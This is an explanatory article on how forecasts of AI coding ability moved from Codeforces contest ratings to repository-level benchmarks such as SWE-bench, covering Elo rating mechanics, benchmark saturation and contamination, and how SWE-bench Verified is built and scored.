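# How AI coding forecasts moved from contest ratings to repository-level tasks

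## What a coding forecast measures and how a target stops being informative

A coding forecast is a prediction of how well AI systems will write and change computer programs by some date. People make these forecasts partly because much of the economy runs on software, and partly because AI research is done largely in code. Researchers write programs to train models, run experiments on them and measure the results. If an AI system could do all of that programming, AI companies could probably build its successors faster. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) turns this reasoning into a quantitative model with milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

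The coding milestone in that model is called Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose between its human software engineers and its AI coding tools, would keep the tools. The definition is clear enough, but no company faces that choice in public, and there is no direct measure of progress toward the milestone. So forecasters predict something they can count and hope it correlates with that progress.

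### A question, its criteria and its proxy

A forecast question is a question about the future that will have one definite answer at a stated time. An example is "Will any AI system solve at least 90% of the problems in RepairTest by 31 December 2027?" RepairTest is an imaginary benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule).

As written, the question would lead to disputes. One company might report 91% after giving its system ten tries at each problem, and another might leave out problems that would not run on its computers. The question's writer therefore adds resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the answer. The score must appear on the benchmark's own leaderboard and cover every problem, with one attempt at each.

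Nearly everyone who forecasts RepairTest scores will care more about some other outcome, such as whether software firms will hand their routine maintenance to AI by 2030. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the score exceeds 90%. She thinks the handover has a 40% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it does not. Her overall probability for the handover is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 31%. Learning that the score passed would raise this to 40%, and learning that it failed would lower it to 10%, so the score is a useful proxy for the handover. If she thought the handover equally likely either way, she would learn nothing about it from the result, however carefully someone had worded the criteria.

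Drift is a change over time in how well a proxy tracks the outcome. In the example, the 40% and the 10% change while the question's wording stays the same. Long-running questions are the most exposed to drift. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) opened in June 2021 and can stay open until June 2081.

### Who forecasts and who measures

On the website Metaculus, volunteers enter probabilities, or distributions over possible dates and values, and the site combines them into a community forecast. The user RyanBeck (2024) posted a typical yes-or-no question there, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* Codeforces is a site for programming contests. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability.

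AI Digest, which explains AI to a general audience, runs a yearly survey in which anyone can forecast a fixed list of AI indicators. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports 421 participants in the 2025 round, most of them recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. They were not a neutral group, since half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute asks similar questions of separate panels of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong forecasting records.

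The AI Futures Project builds its own models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and then founded the project to write a sequel to his earlier scenario of AI's future. The sequel was *AI 2027*, and the project has since revised its dates several times.

Epoch AI and METR mostly supply the numbers. Epoch AI is a research group that runs benchmarks itself and publishes data on AI trends. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, best known for its time horizons, which measure an AI's ability by how long humans take to do the tasks it can complete. The roles overlap, as when Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the resolution decisions for AI Digest's 2025 survey, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

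### When the number fails

A forecasting target can stop being informative in five ways. Four are problems with the number itself: it saturates, it becomes contaminated, its definition changes, or its publisher stops reporting it. The fifth is that the number remains sound but no longer tracks the outcome of interest.

Saturation means that scores are so close to a test's ceiling that the test no longer separates stronger systems from weaker ones. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) traces this process in MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and a forecast question with a threshold of 95% would measure cheating rather than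 ability. GPT-4.1 therefore had about three points of headroom, the distance between the best score so far and the highest meaningful score. By then, the gaps between models were small enough to be random noise.

A test can saturate without its scores bunching together. METR's tasks take humans from seconds to many hours, and when a model solves the hardest ones, METR loses its upper bound on that model's ability. Lee gives the range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 5 to 66 hours. METR had already enlarged its set of tasks by then, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger set as nearly saturated.

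Contamination means that a test's problems or their solutions were in a model's training data. The best-documented case in coding is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct change to the code must pass. In February 2026 OpenAI prompted three models, its own and two competitors', to recall the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, for certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI also found evidence that models succeed more often on problems they have seen, but it did not estimate how many points this exposure adds to a score. Forecasters are therefore working with scores that are too high by an unknown amount, which probably differs between models.

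A forecasting question can become unanswerable if a definition or test set changes. In its 2025 survey, AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. In April, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories, which left the question without an answer.

Smaller changes do harm that is easier to miss, because the question still resolves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives scores on the 484 of 500 problems that its machines can run reliably. In February 2026, Epoch AI also made large improvements to its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act, so a jump in scores at that date may not come from better models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing a modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent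 models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Because the correction was larger for recent models, it also flattened the trend line, so existing forecasts of the trend now applied to a slightly different quantity. Some question writers plan for such changes. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* includes a rule for moving to an updated set of METR tasks if it is clearly a successor of comparable difficulty.

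Publishers also stop reporting scores. OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores and has urged other developers to stop too. AI companies dropped MMLU with less publicity. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some models entirely because its capacity is limited. If it skips the best model, the published record will be lower than the true one, and a forecasting question about the record will resolve on the lower figure.

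Forecasters' expectation that companies will withhold results can distort a forecast. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity problems, was 62%, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had left. Many had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores, since these would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks and bring scrutiny, but the companies published them. Epoch AI gives this reasoning as one of two likely causes of the miss. The other is that respondents did not extend existing trends.

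### When the link fails

A score can rise without any improvement in the outcome it is meant to predict, even when the test is clean and the reporting is honest. Contamination also produces high scores without the matching skill, but those scores fall when the system is tested on fresh problems of the same kind. If the score has instead stopped predicting the outcome, the system does just as well on fresh problems and still cannot do the job.

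RE-Bench is METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a baseline set by human experts. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster expected a best score of 1.1 by the end of the year, and the survey put the actual best score at 1.13. This was very accurate for a forecast, but Epoch AI warns against inferring from the score that AI can now automate AI research. The RE-Bench problems are tidy, they give clear feedback, and few things happen at once, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code.

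Lee expects the gap to widen as AI takes on longer work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. A job that lasts months usually depends on other people and has goals that shift along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. METR's own tests provide some evidence for this. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

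The commentator Naam (2026) tries to quantify the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares time horizons estimated from benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, his benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. His horizons are estimates rather than METR's measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so the multiples are better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

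Real-world effects do not always lag behind scores, though. Prieto (2023) did find that pattern in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Across 69 resolved questions, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power, numbers of research papers and, more weakly, economic indicators. But he doubted that all of these had much to do with AI progress, and most of the questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after. In the 2025 survey, forecasters got most benchmarks about right but expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Discounting real-world effects on the basis of the earlier tournament would have made the revenue forecast worse.

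Much of the disagreement about AI's future is about the link between benchmark scores and automation. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later made about equally accurate forecasts. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think full automation is decades away, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. Questions about scores cannot settle that kind of dispute, because both sides may predict the same scores.

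The AI Futures Project has struggled to link time horizons to the automation of coding. In its April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it rated METR's time-horizon trend as the best individual piece of evidence on when coding will be automated. In the same update, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a change made within a few months because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to forecast uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work.

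### From contest problems to company records

Each new target since 2021 has addressed a failure of an older one, and the targets have generally come closer to the work that forecasters care about. They have also become harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can verify how many problems were solved in a contest, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on Anthropic's internal evidence, and the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues named that assessment as the biggest single influence on their new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

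The older kinds of measure are still in use. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute was still asking about time horizons in the spring of 2026. METR was still extending its tests in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

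| Date | Event | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Metaculus opens its question on competition-level problems | Problems solved at the first try |
| 2023 | SWE-bench appears | Changes to existing code that pass tests |
| January 2024 | RyanBeck asks about winning a Codeforces contest | Place in a contest |
| August 2024 | OpenAI publishes SWE-bench Verified | Code changes, on 500 screened problems |
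| February 2025 | OpenAI publishes SWE-Lancer | Freelance pay for completed jobs |
| March 2025 | METR publishes its first time horizons | Human working time of tasks an AI completes |
| July 2025 | METR publishes a randomised productivity trial | Developers' time with and without AI |
| January 2026 | AI Digest's 2026 survey closes | Benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion |
| February 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified | No replacement of its own yet |
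| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panels | Time horizon at 80% success |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues add uplift and revenue to their model | Speed-up of engineers; company income |
| November 2026 | METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic | Pace of AI progress inside one company |

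## Codeforces ratings and why forecasters stopped using them

In a programming contest, entrants have a few hours to solve a handful of problems. Each problem describes an input and the output that a program must compute from it. The organisers' computers run each program against hidden tests, with limits on time and memory, and it passes or fails. Codeforces holds such contests often and rates the people who take part. The rating suited forecasters of AI because nobody has to judge the quality of the code, and because many people already have ratings, from beginners to the best contest programmers in the world.

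### How the rating works

Codeforces uses a version of Elo, the system that rates chess players, adapted to contests with many entrants. The site's founder, MikeMirzayanov (2015), published the formulas in *Open Codeforces Rating System*. If one contestant has rating Ri and another has rating Rj, the first finishes above the second with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

A contestant's expected chance of finishing ahead of another depends only on the gap between their ratings. The chance is 50% if the ratings are equal, 76% with a lead of 200 points, and 91% with a lead of 400.

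The site uses these probabilities to calculate each contestant's expected place. It adds up the chances that each of the others will finish above her, then adds one because the best place is first. Before one round in 2015, the user tourist, rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7. Petr, another leading contestant, was rated 3029 and had an expected place of about 10.7.

After the contest, the site takes the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places. It then finds the rating that would have given her that mean as her expected place, and moves her rating halfway to it. For example, if ten people rated 1600 compete, each has an expected place of 5.5. For the one who comes second, the geometric mean of 5.5 and 2 is about 3.3. She would have needed a rating of about 1784 to have an expected place of 3.3 against these opponents. That is 184 points above her current rating,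 so she gains 92. The site then makes small corrections to everyone's rating to prevent inflation.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3, one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The highest human rating at the time was 3985, according to the terms of Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*. Under the standard Elo formula, that 1,258-point gap would have given o3 a 1 in 1,397 chance, or 0.07%, of finishing above the top human. o3 would have needed another 858 points to have a 1 in 11 chance.

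### How laboratories rate their models

OpenAI calculated o3's rating from simulated contests rather than live ones. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the procedure and puts an early version of o3 at 2724. The researchers used twelve contests for strong programmers, all held after o3's training data ended. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs, and a trained scoring function ranked them. OpenAI allowed ten submissions and counted a problem as solved if any passed the full set of tests. Human contestants can also resubmit, but during the contest they see results from only some of the tests.

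Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, but a model can attempt every problem at once. OpenAI therefore gave o3 the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. According to OpenAI, o3 would have earned a higher rating if it had been scored on its real speed on a very large computing cluster. The researchers then calculated where o3's total score would have placed it in each contest and chose the rating that made those placings most probable under the Elo formula.

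The large pool of programs mattered a good deal. One contest problem had a difficulty of 1700, meaning that a contestant with that rating has an even chance of solving it. Only 9 of o3's 1,162 programs were correct. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 8% of the time, but ranking the programs let o3 solve the problem on its fourth submission.

OpenAI's ratings for its earlier systems show how much selection can add:

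| System | Estimated rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, and o1-ioi is a version that OpenAI trained further for an olympiad. Its three ratings belong to one and the same model. The 407 points between the lowest and the highest come entirely from how OpenAI chose which programs to submit, and under the Elo formula they would put the better-equipped version ahead of the plain one in 91% of contests.

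Outside researchers measured lower ratings under stricter conditions. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 584 problems from leading contests before solutions appeared online and tested models without outside tools. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, was rated 2116. On a single attempt, it solved 53.5% of problems with difficulties between 2000 and 3000 and none above 3000. With a terminal and a search engine, its rating could reportedly exceed 2700.

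In the same tests, the models' abilities were much more uneven than people's. Most did well on problems that can be solved with a standard technique but rated below 1500 on game theory and other kinds of problem that require a new insight. Even o4-mini-high dropped to about 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judging software. OpenAI had left one contest out of o3's test because grading its interactive problem was inconvenient. The omission probably made little difference to the average, but a forecaster who saw only the 2727 rating could not have known about it.

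Unevenness is also a reason not to take the 1-in-1,397 figure literally. The Elo formula uses one number to describe a competitor in every contest, but a model with strong and weak subjects could beat the best human when the problems suited it and do far worse than expected from its rating when they didn't.

### Why a perfect record has no rating

OpenAI's method fails for a system that always comes first. The method picks the rating that makes the observed placings most probable, but if the system beat everyone, a higher rating always makes that record more probable. A rating of 4000 fits better than 3900, and 5000 fits better still, so no rating fits best.

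Zheng and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about which ratings are plausible before any results come in. The method always gives a finite rating, but for a system with a perfect record, that rating depends heavily on the starting assumption because the results can only raise the estimate.

Entering live contests would not solve the problem either, because once a system is far better than the human contestants, its rating mostly reflects how many contests it has entered. If a system with an expected place of 1.02 wins, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of 1.02 and 1, which is about 1.01, and works out what rating would give that expected place. Its opponents would need to have half the chance of beating it, which corresponds to a rating 120 points higher. Codeforces moves the rating halfway there, so the system gains about 60 points before the corrections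 for inflation. Each further win adds about 60 more, so of two identical systems, one with twenty such wins would be rated roughly 600 points above one with ten.

### From AlphaCode to first place

DeepMind's AlphaCode, from 2022, and its successor AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million programs per problem and chose ten to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as the original and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces. Reasoning models then made hand-built procedures for generating and choosing programs less important. For example, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program without being told to, and used it to check the answers of a faster one.

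Results from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly contest for school students, show the same shift. In 2024, o1-ioi entered under the students' rules, with 50 submissions per problem, and scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal line of about 360. o3 later scored 396 on the same problems with only 50 submissions per problem. In 2025, an OpenAI system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human entrants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

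In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team, at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the championship for university teams. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the system's first answer was right on 11 problems and the hardest took nine submissions (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system combined GPT-5 with an experimental model, neither of which OpenAI had trained specifically for the ICPC. It had the same problem sheet and five-hour limit as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Google's system reached gold-medal level at the same finals (Lin and Cheng, 2025, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*).

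Human competitors kept one important title in 2025, when the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the heuristic division of the AtCoder finals. AtCoder is a Japanese contest site whose yearly finals have two divisions. The heuristic division has an open-ended task on which programs compete for the highest score, and the algorithm division has problems with exact answers. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division.

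A year later, OpenAI won both the heuristic and algorithm divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had picked a heuristic task designed to favour humans. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. It scored 8,300 points, and the runner-up scored 4,300.

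By late summer 2026, OpenAI's models were no longer the only ones that could beat the best human. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra that attempted the 2026 IOI problems during the contest, under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the top human and a gold threshold of 361.12.

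### What forecasters expected

Forecasters did best on a yes-or-no question with a short deadline. RyanBeck asked whether an AI would win a Codeforces contest in 2024, and 489 forecasters put the chance at about 1%. The question resolved No. Sakana AI's ALE-Agent later won a live contest on a different site, a regular AtCoder heuristic contest, after taking the lead with its first submission two hours in.

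Progress on olympiad medals came sooner than forecasters expected. On Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), forecasters gave a median date of 28 November 2025 and only a 25% chance of a date before March 2025. The question resolved as 3 February 2025, probably because OpenAI published o3's score on the 2024 problems that month. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, which required conditions substantially equivalent to the human contestants', resolved Yes.

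Metaculus has a long-running question on when an AI will solve more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS at pass@1, the success rate with one attempt at each problem. APPS is a benchmark of programming problems from contest and practice websites, divided into introductory, interview and competition levels. In July 2025 the median forecast was 5 April 2027. That autumn, even after OpenAI's perfect score at the ICPC, the median was 26 May 2027, seven weeks later than in July.

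This is hard to see as a forecast of ability, because systems that get 11 of 12 world-final problems right on the first try would probably do well on APPS too. But the question requires an APPS score, and OpenAI's 2025 paper on contest programming, for example, reports results on Codeforces, the IOI and two sets of software engineering tasks but doesn't mention APPS. Forecasters may have doubted that anyone would run the old test again. They may also have stopped paying attention, since the number of forecasters on the question rose only from 140 to 141 between the two dates.

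Manifold's rating markets had a similar difficulty. The market on a superhuman rating would pay out if an AI laboratory announced and verified a Codeforces rating above 3,985 by the end of 2025. Its price implied a 69% chance in January 2025, when only three people had traded, then 42% by the end of that month and 68% in April. That month, the price on Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model* implied a similar chance, 69%, that the best score at the end of the year would be 4,000 or more. By July the superhuman-rating market had fallen to 25%, probably mostly because the year was half over and the best ratings Zheng and colleagues could cite in June were still only a little above 2,700.

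It is unclear how Manifold settled either market, but a later score offers a clue. In February 2026 a Codeforces user, dhuamanilu (2026), relayed Google's claim that its new Gemini 3 Deep Think had a rating of 3455 without tools. If that was a record, no AI had reached 3985 by the deadline, and the year's top score fell in a range that traders had given a probability of about 13% in April. They would then have been badly wrong about the rating in a year when an AI outscored every team at the ICPC finals. The ICPC result could not count because the finals do not produce a Codeforces rating.

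The threshold of 3985 was also flawed because the market's criteria fixed it at the top rating of December 2024, although the market's description was about surpassing the best human. In a Codeforces ranking from the spring of 2026, the user Benq was first with 3792. A system with a true rating of 3985 would have beaten Benq three times in four, so an AI could have been better than every active human and still missed the target.

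Prieto found that forecasters in the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament's 111 questions in 2019. The forecasts showed no sign of bias across all the resolved questions, and the underestimates appeared only when Prieto separated the questions by type. The forecasts were not very good overall. About 70% of them beat a uniform guess, but their average log score (a measure that rewards placing high probability on the true value) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus' resolved questions about quantities.

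The early IOI medal fits Prieto's finding about benchmarks. The rating markets may be an exception, because traders seem to have expected too much. A medal has a fixed points cut-off, and a laboratory has good reason to announce that its system has passed it. A rating of 4000 is at the far end of a human scale, where estimates are unstable, and it makes less good publicity than winning a famous contest. A forecaster who applied the tournament's lesson by raising every forecast would have done well on the medal but probably worse on the rating.

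### Why forecasters moved on

Forecasters began to look beyond contest ratings while AI systems still had plenty of room to improve on them. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, and at the end of 2024 the best published AI rating was still more than 1,200 points below the top human's. The ceiling on ratings therefore can't have been the original cause of the shift, though it is the most obvious one now. In 2026 a contest can show that the best systems beat everyone, but it can show little about how they differ from one another.

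Ratings that laboratories estimated privately were a problem throughout. A laboratory chooses the contests, the number of programs, the tools and the treatment of speed, and these choices can move a rating by several hundred points. Some question writers tried to control them. Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* limits computing resources to $80 per contest and requires an automated agent that competes through the site itself. In June 2025 its creator added that a period with no such agent on Codeforces would resolve to 0%, however strong the laboratories' unreleased systems might be. Still, forecasters have since turned to companies' internal records, which outsiders can check even less, so they evidently accept private numbers that measure what they care about.

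A contest problem comes with a complete specification, fits on a page or two and is judged automatically. Programmers at work, by contrast, spend much of their time working out what the problem is, reading other people's code and trying not to break it. OpenAI's results suggest that contest skill and practical skill can improve at different rates. Between o1-preview and o1, the Codeforces rating rose by 415 points, enough for o1 to finish ahead of o1-preview in 92% of contests. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style tasks spread over several files, the first-attempt success rate rose by only about three percentage points. A forecaster who knew only the rating would have expected a much larger improvement in practical work.

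Contest ratings and practical skill were still linked. From o1 to o3, the Codeforces rating rose by about 1,050 points and the score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 22.8 percentage points. Both improvements followed the same expansion of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct results. Forecasters could therefore see from the contest rating that something important had changed, but a given rating gain did not correspond to a consistent gain in practical skill.

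Changes in what laboratories report are a weaker explanation. OpenAI's best-known contest results of 2025 and 2026 were medals and placings, which forecasters cannot use to resolve a question about ratings. But Google was still using Codeforces in February 2026. Results can also be missing without a change in reporting policy. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) omits a Codeforces result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 because the connection to OpenAI's service kept timing out.

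Growing interest in automated AI research would have drawn forecasters away from contests in any case, since a five-hour contest has little in common with that work. Some forecasters tried to estimate directly how long practical use would lag behind contest success. In January 2025, the price on a Manifold market implied a 73% chance that "entry level" AI programmers would be in industry use within two years of superhuman performance on a competitive programming benchmark. By April, a version with a five-year limit stood at 92%. Traders thus expected contest success to come first and useful AI programmers to follow fairly soon, which makes the second event the one worth forecasting.

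Forecasters seem to have started moving away from Codeforces ratings because contest problems were narrow and what people wanted to know had changed. The ceiling made them unlikely to go back.

### What contests still measure

Contests use new problems, an advantage few benchmarks share. Problems from a live final have no time to enter a model's training data, and human experts work on them under the same time limit. That makes a strong result hard to dismiss as memorisation.

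The time a system needs can also be informative after its score has reached the maximum. In OpenAI's tests on earlier AtCoder contests, its system typically solved every problem in under an hour. At the 2026 finals, it needed about three hours for the fourth problem and longer for the fifth. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, told viewers that the system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier, according to The Decoder. A pass-or-fail count on easier contests would not have shown that improvement. The match was an exhibition at an event that OpenAI sponsored, but human finalists faced the same problems on the same day, and the standings were public.

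Weaker and cheaper systems still have room to improve. On the 2025 IOI problems, a small Nemotron model scored 130 points before Ginsburg's specialised training and 291 after it. A procedure that uses extra computation at test time to repeatedly generate, test and revise solutions then raised the score to 468, above that year's gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Such results remain useful to forecasters who want to know how quickly contest ability spreads from the leading laboratories to small models, and how much computing that takes.

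Heuristic contests avoid part of the ceiling problem. Their tasks have no perfect answer within reach, so a better program can always score higher, and two systems that both beat every human can still get very different scores. However, the margin is hard to interpret. Psyho's estimate of a few more days of human work puts it in units a forecaster can use, but he stressed that the number was hard to predict.

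## SWE-bench: how it is scored and how forecasts on it fared

SWE-bench consists of repository-level tasks, which require a system to change an existing code base rather than write a short program from scratch. The problems come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. People report bugs or request features in a project by opening an "issue". A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. A resolved issue therefore comes with a solution the maintainers accepted, and often with tests.

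### From a GitHub issue to a score

One SWE-bench problem comes from Sphinx, a program that generates software documentation. A user reported that a Sphinx extension did not properly format the heading "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. A developer fixed the bug and wrote tests, and the maintainers merged the work.

To turn this into a *SWE-bench* problem, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the code as it stood before the fix, split the developer's pull request into the solution and the tests, and hid both. An AI system gets only the old code and the text of the issue, and must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove.

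A script then installs a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. Some tests, called fail-to-pass tests, fail on the old code and pass with the developer's solution, so they check whether the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests succeed before and after the developer's fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The system solves the problem only if its patch passes every test, and the score is the percentage of problems solved.

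On the Sphinx problem, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained found the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The patch failed a test that generated documentation with the setting off, so it scored zero, the same as an empty file.

SWE-bench started from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. The researchers kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped any problem where no test went from failing to passing or where the code would not install. This left 2,294 problems.

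Unlike a contestant, a SWE-bench system has to navigate other people's code and change it without breaking it. The average code base has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the average solution changes 33 lines. Claude 2, the best model in the first tests, solved 1.96% of the problems when a keyword search chose which files it saw, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the developer had edited.

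### How OpenAI chose the 500 Verified problems

Some of the original problems were unfair. In one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the AI system could not see, so a system could respond sensibly to the report and still fail.

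OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue description was and for how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed any problem that received at least one rating of 2 or 3. At least one developer objected to the description in 38.3% of cases and to the tests in 61.1%. With other faults included, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems, which left about 540. To make the final set of 500, it kept as many of the longer tasks as possible and chose the rest at random.

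Scores depended heavily on the choice of problems. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the Verified set with the best publicly available scaffold. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which is consistent with OpenAI having removed impossible ones.

Most of the remaining tasks are short. The developers estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour, so a system could fail all 45 and still score 91%. These estimates are probably too low. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites a small check by METR, whose engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes. Brand and Denain also point out that nearly half the problems come from one project, the web framework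 Django, and that 87% are bug fixes.

### What the tests leave out

OpenAI removed vague issues, which made the benchmark fairer but less like a programmer's job. A developer can ask the user to clarify an unclear report, but a SWE-bench system gets a fixed description and one attempt.

SWE-bench's scoring also leaves out code review. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 of the original human solutions and did not tell the reviewers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, although the projects had merged all of them, so METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. After the adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. On average,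 the share of problems with a mergeable patch was 24 percentage points below the share the benchmark counted as solved.

Many of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code that the tests did not cover, or did not really fix the bug. A human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, but the AI systems had no opportunity to do so, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

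The evidence of drift is weaker. The benchmark score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the merge rate. When METR counted only models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year and was no longer statistically significant.

Maintainability is harder to test because problems with it appear later. SWE-bench runs its tests once, on one version of the code, so a patch that passes gets the same score whether or not it makes later changes harder.

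### How precise a score is

The 500 problems are a sample of the many similar ones that OpenAI could have used. If a system would solve a share p of such problems in the long run, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error for a score of 80% on 500 problems is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The score will be within 3.5 points of the long-run rate about 95% of the time.

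A forecast question might ask whether any system will score at least 80%. A system with a long-run rate of 79% has about a 30% chance of reaching that score by luck. The question still has a clear answer because its criteria refer to the score, but a narrow Yes is weak evidence that the system's long-run rate is above 80%.

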